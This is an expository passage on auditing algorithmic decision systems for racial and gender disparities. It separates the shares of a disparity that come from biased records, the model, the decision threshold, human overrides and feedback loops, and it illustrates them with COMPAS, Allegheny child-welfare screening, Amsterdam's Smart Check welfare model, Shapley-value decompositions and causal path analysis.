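Suppose one county has 800 white and 200 Black defendants, another has 200 white and 800 Black defendants, and both release half of each group. The first county then starts following a new recommendation and releases 70% of each group, while the second still releases half. Across both counties, the release rate is now 66% for white defendants and 54% for Black defendants, a gap of 12 points, although each county still releases Black and white defendants at the same rate. The gap arose because only the county with more white defendants raised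 its release rate, but an auditor who looked only at the combined figures could wrongly blame the model or prejudiced judges.

Release practices vary widely between Kentucky counties. *Justice on a Budget* reports that in 2018, courts released 17% of defendants in Boyd County without imposing a financial condition, compared with 65% in neighboring Lawrence County. KyPolicy's *Kentucky Has an Arbitrary Justice System Across Counties*, an advocacy group's opinion piece based on court data, gives a range from 5% in McCracken County to 68% in Martin County. Some of the variation may reflect different kinds of cases. *Judging Risk* reports a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

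One way to remove such differences is to remove the decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky program that automatically released low-level arrestees with no bail. The program cut total hours in detention by 43% but increased missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. It had no statistically significant effect on new arrests.

### Child-welfare workers who narrowed the gap

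Human discretion can also reduce a racial disparity. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score from software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, then decide whether to send the case for investigation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of these decisions with what the software alone would have produced. Relying only on the software would have led to a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The actual gap, after the workers' decisions, was 9 points.

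In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the software couldn't take into account. The smaller gap doesn't prove that their decisions were better. If some of the 20 points reflected real differences in danger to children, workers could have narrowed the gap by missing children who needed help. If the 20 points came from unequal reporting or record-keeping, the workers were correcting an error. Telling which happened requires evidence of how safe the children were, which an adherence test doesn't provide.

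Together, the Allegheny and Virginia results make it hard to defend a rule that people should always follow the score or always be free to overrule it. The doctors in the care management program barely changed the racial mix that the scores produced. An institution has to test its own staff separately for each group, because Virginia's judges were lenient to young defendants and harsh to Black defendants in the same courtrooms.

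### Capacity and local thresholds

A disparity can change even if everyone follows the score. Suppose a clinic scores 1,000 patients from each of two groups and gives extra care to those with the highest scores.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 20 | 10 |
| 80 to 89 | 60 | 50 |
| 70 to 79 | 120 | 140 |

If the clinic has 30 places, it takes everyone with a score of at least 90, and group B's selection rate is half of group A's. With 140 places, the threshold falls to 80 and the impact ratio rises to 60/80, or 0.75. With 400 places, the clinic takes 200 patients from each group and the disparity disappears. A budget cut that reduced the places from 400 to 30 would bring the disparity back, without anyone changing the model or making a biased decision.

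This example has a disparity only at the top of the range, but other score distributions could produce the opposite pattern. The auditor can check which pattern applies by testing a series of thresholds on the stored scores and recording the gap at each one. If the gap changes sharply near the threshold in use, part of the disparity depends on capacity, and adding places might reduce it more cheaply than building a new model.

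Virginia set its threshold to meet a quota of diverting a quarter of defendants. The score ranked defendants but didn't estimate how likely each was to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges were more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties that offered an alternative, such as mental health treatment. Two people with the same score and the same ticked box could therefore receive different sentences because only one of their counties had a treatment program.

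A full-adherence simulation assumes that every recommended alternative is available, so it may attribute a jail sentence to a judge's discretion when the cause was a lack of treatment places. The auditor should record which options the decision-maker had in each case before treating a departure from the score as a choice.

### Decisions create the next records

The tests so far treat the records as fixed, but a system's decisions also help create the records its next version will train on. Suppose a police department has ten patrols and two districts, North and South. Each district has 500 offenses a year, and each patrol detects 10 of them. In the first year, the department sends six patrols to North and four to South out of habit.

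It then buys software that forecasts recorded offenses. The software correctly forecasts more in North, and the chief adopts a rule of sending eight patrols to the district with the higher forecast.

| | North | South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual offenses each year | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Patrols, year 1 | 6 | 4 | |
| Recorded offenses, year 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Patrols, year 2 | 8 | 2 | |
| Recorded offenses, year 2 | 80 | 20 | 60 |

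If the department had kept its old patrol pattern, the year 2 gap would have been 20 again, so that part is inherited from the institution's habits. The other 40 come from the rule the chief used to turn the system's forecasts into patrols. The model added nothing to the gap, because it forecast the recorded offenses as well as any model could.

An audit can easily miss the 40 points. If the vendor retrains the software on the year 2 records, a model that fits those records as well as possible will show a gap of 60 points. An auditor who arrives in year 3 and compares the model only with its training data will classify all 60 as inherited. To separate the 40 points from the rest, she needs the records from before the system was introduced and a log of where the patrols went.

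Sending patrols in proportion to recorded offenses would keep the gap in this example from growing but wouldn't correct it. North would keep getting six patrols and producing 60 records, and South would keep getting four and producing 40. The records would seem to confirm the forecast every year, even though the districts are identical.

There were 10 recorded offenses per patrol in each district in each year, so the difference in records comes entirely from the difference in patrols.

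The same check works when the districts differ. Suppose North has 600 offenses and South has 400, so a patrol detects 12 in North and 8 in South. Five patrols in each district would record 60 and 40, as in the first year above. Under the chief's rule, the next year's records would be 96 and 16, which makes North appear to have six times as many offenses as South when it really has 1.5 times as many. The rate per patrol still gives the right ratio, 12 to 8. In a real city, extra patrols in one place may each find fewer new offenses. Residents also report many crimes themselves, so the auditor would need to separate offenses that patrols discovered from those that victims reported.

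A sentence can raise a person's later risk score by becoming part of their record. Virginia's score counted earlier spells in jail or prison, and this input contributed more than any other to the gap between Black and white defendants' scores. If a judge jails a Black defendant but gives probation to a white defendant with the same score, the Black defendant may have a higher score when both return to court. A later equal-score test would then compare him with people who share that higher score.

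Jail can also keep part of a person's record shorter. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just above Virginia's threshold, who were more likely to be jailed, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, at least partly because people in custody have less opportunity to commit crimes. Since jail can add to another part of the record, its net effect on the next score depends on how many points each part carries.

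## Dividing a disparity into shares

An auditor who finds that both the records and the model contribute to a disparity will probably have to say how much comes from each. A court may want to know whether the vendor or the county did most of the harm, and an institution with a limited budget may want to repair the larger source first. Several methods calculate these shares by comparing the disparity with what it would have been if one source had been different. The results can change a great deal depending on which comparison the auditor chooses.

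### What a threshold adds

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, start with a company that automates its hiring. In the last round decided by people, the company hired 49% of the women who applied and 51% of the men. The new model's only input is each applicant's sex, so the most accurate score it can give is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. The company hires anyone who scores at least 0.5, so it hires all the men and none of the women. This widens the gap in hiring rates from 2 percentage points to 100.

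Plecko and Bareinboim attribute 2 of the 100 points to the past outcomes and 98 to the threshold. They measure the threshold's part with the margin complement, which is the amount by which the threshold moves a person's score:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

S is the score, t is the threshold, and 1(S ≥ t) is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. M is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for a man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for a woman. The difference is 0.98, which gives the 98 points.

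A better fit to the records would not remove the extra gap, as in the earlier case of a lender that approves all of one group and none of another. The 98 points therefore count as introduced disparity only if the threshold is part of the design. The company could remove them by using the same scores differently. If it held a lottery in which each applicant's chance of a job equaled their score, it would again hire 49% of women and 51% of men. With a threshold of 0.45, it would hire everyone and the gap would disappear.

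Most real models give people in the same group different scores, so the effect is usually smaller. Real scores are also not the best possible, and for these Plecko and Bareinboim add a third part. Without the causal paths described below, their split is:

gap in decisions = gap in outcomes + (gap in average scores − gap in outcomes) + (gap in decisions − gap in average scores)

Suppose that two groups' default rates in a lender's records are 10 percentage points apart, the model's average predicted risks are 14 points apart, and the refusal rates are 30 points apart. Then 10 points of the gap in refusals come from the recorded outcomes, 4 from the model's errors and 16 from the threshold. The lender can calculate these shares from a table of scores, outcomes and decisions if the scores are probabilities and it knows the outcome for everyone it scored. It usually won't know whether the applicants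 it refused would have defaulted.

### Three paths from group to decision

Two systems with the same gap can produce it in different ways. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and divide each part of the gap among three kinds of path. In the hiring example, they would be:

- **Direct:** the difference that would remain if an applicant's sex changed but her education and everything else that sex influences stayed the same.
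- **Indirect:** the difference that runs through something sex influences, such as education.
- **Spurious:** the difference that comes from something associated with sex but not caused by it. The men who applied might happen to be older, for example.

Writing DE, IE and SE for the three effects, Y for the past outcome and M for the margin complement, the decomposition for the best possible score is:

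gap in decisions = [DE(Y) + DE(M)] − [IE(Y) + IE(M)] − [SE(Y) + SE(M)]

The minus signs appear only because the paper measures the last two effects in the opposite direction, from men to women. To estimate the direct effect, an analyst predicts each woman's chance of being hired, predicts it again for a man with the same education and background, and averages the differences.

Plecko and Bareinboim extend their example with a PhD that makes hiring more likely. The numbers here are invented.

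| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a PhD | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Past hiring rate without a PhD | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Past hiring rate with a PhD | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| Past hiring rate, everyone | 35% | 55% | 20 |
| Hired with a threshold of one half | 50% | 70% | 20 |

In the past, men were 10 points more likely to be hired than women with the same education, so the direct effect was 10. The other 10 points were indirect: 20% more of the men had a PhD, and a PhD raised the chance of being hired by 50 points. The threshold then hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else, which removes the direct effect and doubles the indirect one. An auditor who compared only the totals would report that the software had changed nothing. (Plecko and Bareinboim's own formulas for this example show amplification on both paths, but those formulas hold for a qualification measured on a continuous scale,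 not for a degree that people either have or lack.)

The researchers used the MIMIC-IV hospital records to test an intensive care rule that would give the closest monitoring to the half of patients at highest risk of death or a long stay. The direct effect made Black patients less likely than White patients to get this monitoring, but differences in diagnosis, test results, age and earlier health made them more likely to.

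US discrimination law can allow an employer to use a factor that disadvantages a group if the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim suggest that regulators should say whether this permission covers only differences that already exist in the outcome, which they call weak business necessity, or also any difference the threshold adds, which they call strong business necessity.

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate whole profiles of people. A scoring tool takes applicants' education and age from the real world and changes only the decision. A generative model can also change how education and age relate to sex, so the analyst has to replace the real-world mechanisms with the model's and track the effect on each path.

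### What the paths show for COMPAS

Plecko and Bareinboim also applied their method to the Broward County data, comparing white defendants with everyone else. They treated age and sex as background differences, and assumed that race could influence juvenile offenses, earlier offenses and the severity of the charge. The outcome was reoffending within two years.

Race had a statistically significant direct effect on the COMPAS score but not on reoffending in the records. The indirect effect was smaller in the score than in the records, and the spurious effects did not differ significantly between the two. Turning the score into a yes-or-no prediction added a pronounced further effect on every path.

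This is better evidence of introduced disparity than ProPublica's regression, which did not compare the racial difference in scores with the racial difference in outcomes. It still doesn't show that COMPAS used race, because race isn't one of the tool's inputs. In this analysis, "direct" means any effect that does not run through the variables the researchers listed, and their list left out most of the questionnaire. If they had added the answers to the diagram, some or all of the direct effect would have counted as indirect. A small minority of defendants accounted for most of the direct effect, so an auditor with the answers could start with those cases.

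The method assumes that the diagram is right and that no factor missing from it influences both ends of an arrow. Plecko and Bareinboim name this as their main limitation. Even with a correct diagram, the data may not determine a single answer. For those cases, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) offers a way to calculate upper and lower bounds.

The most important assumption is that a new arrest means a new offense. Plecko and Bareinboim describe the first part of their split as inherited from the "true outcome", but in Broward County that part comes from arrest records. Uneven policing could also explain why they found no direct effect there, because it would add to one group's arrests both before and after release. People with the same number of earlier arrests could then have the same number of later ones even though their conduct differed.

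### The 79 to 21 split

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, attribute 79.42% of the bias in COMPAS to the dataset and 20.58% to the model. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, they used a logistic regression trained on the Broward data as a stand-in for the model.

They compared how often Black people and everyone else received a high-risk rating. In the dataset, the rate for everyone else was 0.4821 of the rate for Black people. In the model's predictions, it was 0.3755. Equal treatment would give a ratio of 1, so the shortfall grew from 0.5179 to 0.6245. There are two ways to express the increase:

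growth over the dataset = (0.6245 − 0.5179) / 0.5179 = 20.58%

share of the final disparity = (0.6245 − 0.5179) / 0.6245 = 17.07%

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai calculate the growth correctly, but then subtract it from 100% and call the remainder the dataset's share. If a model widened a gap from 10 points to 20, for example, the growth would be 100%, and the same subtraction would attribute none of the gap to the dataset, even though half of it was there from the start. On their own figures, the dataset's share should be about 83% and the model's about 17%.

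Even the 17% figure depends on the scale used to measure the disparity. The same two ratios mean that Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to get a high-risk rating in the dataset and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. If we measure the disparity as the amount by which those figures exceed 1, the model's share is 35%.

There is a bigger problem with what Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the dataset. According to their appendix, the outcome they used was DecileScore, the score COMPAS gave each person, so their regression learned to imitate COMPAS. They attribute the 0.4821 to the data, but it already includes any bias that the makers of COMPAS introduced. Comparing COMPAS with a copy of itself can't show how much bias the tool added to what was already in the arrest records.

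Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute the increase to a model amplifying bias in arrests, but the regression's label was not arrest. They also argue that COMPAS probably amplifies the bias in its own database by at least as much as the stand-in did. Showing this would require the data used to build COMPAS, but the Broward file contains its output. When they later turn to accuracy, they acknowledge that the original dataset doesn't show who reoffended and use a second one that does.

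Several other details make the exact shares hard to rely on. The main text counts scores of 6 or more as high risk, while the appendix counts scores of 5 or more. The 60,789 records combine three COMPAS scores, for missing court, reoffending and violence. The article also estimates that being Black raises a person's score by 12 to 19%, all else being equal, including criminal history. But the variables listed in its appendix include no count of earlier offenses, and they do include the level of supervision that COMPAS recommended, which probably depends on the score.

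The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a simple model trained to copy biased ratings produced a larger racial gap than the ratings themselves. The difference was statistically significant, and the result was similar for Hispanic people, whose ratio fell from 0.59 to 0.52. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe an earlier mortgage study by one of them, in which the predictions again had a larger racial gap than the dataset. The method suits that study better because the label was whether a real lender had approved the application.

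ProPublica's published figures allow a rough estimate of the quantity that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai sought. The gap between Black and white defendants was 12 percentage points in the rate of new arrests and 24 percentage points in the rate of medium or high scores. So about half of the gap in scores was already in the arrest records, and the rest arose between the records and the thresholded score. ProPublica's cutoff error makes both groups' arrest rates too high, and the half that arose after the records combines the faults of COMPAS with the effect of the threshold. But the estimate does compare the tool with the outcome it was supposed to predict.

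### Why the order of repair matters

Suppose an auditor can test a system with its records repaired, its model repaired, or both. The gap is 30 points at the start.

| Records | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | 30 |
| Repaired | Faulty | 6 |
| Faulty | Repaired | 10 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0 |

If she repairs the records first, the gap falls by 24 points, and repairing the model removes the other 6. If she repairs the model first, the gap falls by 20 points, and repairing the records removes only 10. The records' share of the disparity is 80% in the first order and 33% in the second.

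The two answers differ because 14 of the 30 points occur only when both faults are present, like the harm from past spending in the care management software, so fixing either fault removes them. The definitions used here assign these 14 points to the model by convention. Inherited disparity is what remains when the model is replaced and the records are left unchanged, so 10 points count as inherited and 20 as introduced.

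Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, construct an example in which nearly all of the lost accuracy depends on both the data and the model. In the training data, one subgroup has the wrong labels. A flexible model learns the errors and is 80% accurate on correctly labeled test cases, while a simpler model can't fit them and is 100% accurate. Someone who looks only at the algorithms will blame the flexible model for the lost 20 points, and someone who looks only at the data will blame the labels. Either correcting the labels or using the simpler model would have prevented the loss.

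### Averaging over the orders

The usual answer is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players. The auditor calculates each source's contribution in every possible order and takes the average. In the example, the records' share is (24 + 10)/2, or 17 points, and the model's share is (6 + 20)/2, or 13.

Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, give the formula for any number of sources n:

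share of source i = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the gap when only the sources in S are faulty, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before source i. In the example, v is 10 for the records alone, 6 for the model alone and 30 for both, so the records' share is ½ × 10 + ½ × (30 − 6) = 17.

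The argument for this formula is that it is the only one that meets four reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the total gap, a source that never changes the gap must get a share of zero, and two sources that always have the same effect must get equal shares. If an auditor adds two measures together, each source's share of the combined measure must equal the sum of its shares under the two separate measures.

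The Shapley share doesn't predict how much a repair will reduce the disparity. In the example, the records' share is 17 points, but repairing them removes 24 points if the auditor does it first and 10 if she does it second. The formula divides the overlap equally because there is no basis for assigning more of it to either source. A manager who can make only one repair should look at the four gaps in the table instead.

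The shares also depend on how the auditor chooses to list the sources. Suppose a 12-point gap disappears if someone repairs either the records or the model, so each gets 6 points. If the auditor instead lists the model's inputs and threshold separately, and repairing either of those would also close the gap, each of the three sources gets 4 points. The model's share rises from half to two-thirds, even though the system hasn't changed.

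*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses a two-stage version that economists developed to study income inequality. It first divides unfairness among groups of people, then divides each group's part among the model's inputs. An auditor could similarly start by dividing the gap into one share for records and one for design. The records' share would then stay at 6 however finely she divided the design's share, but she would still have to justify the first division.

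### What counts as having no fault

Yona and colleagues applied a version of the Shapley value to a model that classifies faces as male or female. They trained it on 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people, and tested it on a more balanced set. It was 94% accurate overall, but its accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher for white men than for Black women. The method assigned 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data.

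That result depends heavily on the baseline, a hypothetical algorithm that is equally accurate for every group, even if its accuracy is low. Yona and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always returns the same answer, but calling every face male would be right about all the men and none of the women. A coin toss would be equally accurate for both groups. The researchers acknowledge that a measure combining equality with accuracy could assign less of the responsibility to the algorithm.

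How the method removes data matters even more. It trains the algorithm on random subsets of the photographs, from very small to complete, and compares it with the baseline each time. Because the baseline never has a gap, the algorithm's share is its own average gap across the subsets. But a random half of an unbalanced collection is usually just as unbalanced. The calculation therefore rarely tests balanced data, and the 0.8 points don't measure how much a balanced collection would have helped. The method's values for individual photographs suggest it might have helped considerably, since pictures of Black women improved equality the most and pictures of men reduced it.

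All of these calculations require access to the system. Dutta and colleagues consider what an outsider can do without it. Suppose two exam scores are always identical, and a university uses only the first to choose its students. Someone who can rerun the decision, leaving out one score at a time, will find that the first score is responsible for the whole disparity and the second for none. Someone with only the files can't tell the two scores apart, because both have the same link to group and decision. Dutta and colleagues therefore call their measure for outsiders a "potential" contribution.

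*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), which studies credit decisions, makes a similar criticism of SHAP, a popular tool that uses Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. SHAP can identify the inputs associated with a disparity, but it can't separate the effect of race on the decision from the effect of past inequality on applicants' finances. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) tries to combine the two approaches by calculating Shapley shares for causal paths instead of inputs. Its shares depend on the causal diagram as well as the averaging rule.

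### Can race be a cause?

Dividing a gap into direct and indirect effects of race assumes that race is a cause, and many statisticians and philosophers object to that. One tradition in statistics holds that something can be a cause only if somebody could, at least in principle, change it. An experimenter can give one patient a drug and another a placebo, but she can't assign people a race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reviews the main replies:

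- Greiner and Rubin (2011) study the perception of race instead, which an experimenter can change by putting a different name on a resume. Critics answer that perception is only one part of race.
- Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of things such as a name, a dialect or a neighborhood, some of which can change while others stay the same.
- Followers of the computer scientist Judea Pearl deny that a cause has to be something people can physically change.

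A deeper objection is that the question of what would have happened to a Black defendant if he had been white may not have a clear meaning. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that we first have to say what race is and which version of the person we are imagining. If race is a social position, it may partly consist of where people live, how police treat them and which schools they attend. Changing the defendant's race while holding all of that fixed might change nothing but his skin color. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports this criticism from Kohler-Hausmann, along with Hu's argument that causal claims about race involve moral and political judgments that can't be removed.

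*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) leaves race out of its analysis partly for this reason. It also raises a second problem that would remain even if philosophers settled the first. Two causal models can fit the same data but imply different things about what would have happened to a particular person, and the standard simplifying assumption about random variation often leads to a model that is wrong about that person.

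The dispute affects the shares. Plecko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a background factor that race does not influence, so a difference due to neighborhood would count as spurious. In a city where landlords and lenders kept Black families out of some areas, race clearly influenced where people live, and the same difference should count as indirect. Moving one variable in the diagram can therefore reclassify a difference from coincidence to an effect of race, even though the data are the same.

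The seriousness of the objection depends on which shares the auditor reports. It mostly doesn't apply to a paired-resume audit, because the experimenter actually changes the name and claims only to measure how a recruiter or a model responds to it. It also doesn't apply to the division into outcomes, scores and thresholds. In the hiring example, the company can compute the 2 points and the 98 without imagining any woman as a man, and it could test the threshold's part by changing the threshold. The objection applies much more strongly to the claim that race had a direct effect on COMPAS scores, because that claim depends on what the researchers held fixed when they compared people of different races.

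## Choosing the fix that matches the source

Once an institution knows roughly where a disparity comes from, it has to choose a fix. This table lists a fix for each source, a way to check whether it worked, and a sign that it was the wrong choice.

| Source | Fix | Check that it worked | Sign that it was the wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Train on a label closer to the target | Compare old and new scores with a third measure, such as blood tests | The gap shrinks only on the new label itself |
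| Uneven records | Remeasure a sample of cases and correct the labels or inputs | Compare with evidence from outside the institution | The gap in the records closes, but the outside gap stays or grows |
| Amplification | Change the model's size, training or inputs | Retrain many times and compare the output gap with the label gap | Every version has about the same gap |
| Threshold | Move the threshold or add places | Count who gets selected in live use | The gap is similar at every threshold |
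| Human use | Change the guidance, or review overrides by group | Repeat the equal-score test | Following the score exactly would leave the same gap |
| Institutional practice | Change access to care, patrols or recruitment | Follow what happens to people, whatever their scores | The practice changes, but people's outcomes don't |

A check is only useful if it relies on evidence that the fault hasn't affected. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from software that outlines objects in photographs. When the researchers raised label corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured on the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured on clean ones. A team with only the corrupted labels would have thought its software was becoming fairer.

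Selective labels can mislead a team in a similar way. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers systems that use predictions to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected people. Such a system can reduce the measured disparity by exploiting errors in those predictions, without reducing the true disparity.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigated, and make the screening less biased than it was with caseworkers. It later gave journalists the model's code and summaries of its test results. The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports'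 *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that this judgment was subjective.

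More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The training data therefore came from people someone had already found suspicious, while the model would have to score every applicant.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which institutions rarely do, and found a bias in the opposite direction.

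| | More often wrongly flagged, by citizenship | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Lighthouse's figures for the original model suggest that the bias against migrants may have come from something other than the model's design, although the first two rows alone seem to point to the design.

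| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

These percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch people in the data had the "investigation-worthy" label, compared with 47% of the Dutch. As in the COMPAS dispute, almost any imperfect model would have a higher false positive rate for the group with the higher base rate. The model may therefore have inherited some of the disparity from the labels. Those labels could have reflected real differences in the applications, past investigators' prejudice, or how caseworkers chose whom to investigate.

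### The repair and the pilot

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalize the second row of that table, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It did this by reweighting the training data, which makes some records count for more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones have the "investigation-worthy" label. Weighting each of those 60 by 0.83 and each of the 40 by 1.25 brings both totals to 50. The designer then adjusts the remaining records in the opposite direction, so that nationality no longer predicts the label.

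Reweighting is a good fix if the groups really make errors at the same rate and the records are wrong. If the difference is real, reweighting teaches the model to underestimate one group's errors and overestimate the other's. Neither Lighthouse nor Pulitzer Center describes the city testing which was true. If migrants made more mistakes because the forms were hard to complete in a second language, for example, clearer forms might have helped them more than a different model.

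In testing, reweighting left Western and non-Western applicants with almost the same share of wrongful flags, and internal tests showed that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, as had the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else.

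In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more accurate than theirs. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

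### Why the decline is hard to explain

The excess of flags is the easiest part to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases are worth investigating tends to score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The low threshold might also account for some of the reversal, which the city could check by recalculating the pilot's disparities at several thresholds.

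Overcorrection could have contributed to the rest, since weights chosen to cancel a large gap in old data will overshoot if the gap among new applicants is smaller. But the same reweighted model had been balanced by nationality in earlier tests, so something else must have changed by the time of the pilot. The gap between men and women also reversed, although the city had not reweighted by sex. The applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or staff may have judged flagged cases differently once their verdicts had real consequences.

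Chance may have played a part too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% difference would then mean 88 women and 72 men, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 30%, the same 22% difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Lighthouse had few ways to separate these causes. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for one characteristic at a time. The city also couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data. During the pilot, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no caseworker screening decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's.

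A more informative experiment would run the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications and have staff investigate a random sample of the people neither model flagged. If the original model also wrongly flagged more Dutch people, the applicants or the staff's judgments had changed. If it still wrongly flagged more migrants, the reweighting had overcorrected.

### More data with the same fault

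Another common fix for a biased model is to collect more data about the group it treats badly. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) tests what happens when the new labels have the same bias as the old ones. It studies active learning, in which a program chooses which records people label next. Some versions choose records that should make the model fairer.

Li and colleagues first experimented with US census data that labeled people by whether their income was above $50,000, which was true of about a third of men and a tenth of women. To imitate an employer who uses income as a stand-in for skill, they created a second label by changing randomly chosen women from negative to positive until the share of positives was the same for women and men. They treated the second label as the target but had the program learn from the original one, starting with 10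 people and adding one at a time up to 200.

On the original label, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank as the program added data. On the target, it grew.

For example, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right for 90% of women and 67% of men according to the records, so it appears to serve women better. A program that tries to help the group with less accurate predictions would therefore collect more data about men. But measured against the target, the model is right for only 67% of women and misses every woman who qualifies.

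The researchers found the same pattern in a set of 1,471 tweets labeled for offensive language, some of them in African American English. For each tweet, they used the label from whichever annotator had the largest racial disparity. As the program acquired more labels, the accuracy gap measured on these labels approached zero, while the gap on more careful labels widened. The data collection method that looked fairest on the biased labels was the least fair. The researchers deliberately chose bad labels and simulated the census target, so the study shows that extra data can do harm but not how often it does.

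In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed the disadvantaged group from the training data. They tested the models on unaltered data and measured the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of people with the good outcome whom a model correctly identifies. In six of eight comparisons, removing the group did not significantly widen this gap. Mislabeling 20% of the group's positive cases often widened it more. In a set of chest X-rays, for example, mislabeling widened the gap between men and women from 0.01 to 0.09, while leaving women out widened it to 0.06.

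Ceccon and colleagues conclude that, with this much label bias, leaving the group out can be better than including it, but their results support this only weakly. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the improvement was larger than its standard deviation across repeated runs in only one.

Their more useful finding is that label bias did the most harm where the other inputs revealed which group a person belonged to, as with the admissions essays and applications that revealed applicants' sex. Removing those clues reduced the damage. Another option is to remove the suspect labels. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) proposes a method for finding and discarding them that outperformed competing approaches on hate speech data.

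### When removing race does harm

Hiding group membership can backfire when the label is sound but an input is less reliable for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied predictions of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. One input was whether a close relative had had the disease. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report such a relative (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely not to know, although they had more cancer themselves.

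Among White participants, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years. Among Black participants, the figure was 0.98, so a reported family history had almost no predictive value. A model without race has to use one compromise figure for everyone. This model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants.

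Zink and colleagues then let the model use race, both on its own and in combination with family history. The predictions matched observed risk better in both groups, and Black participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. Removing race from such a tool could therefore lead doctors to recommend screening to fewer Black patients.

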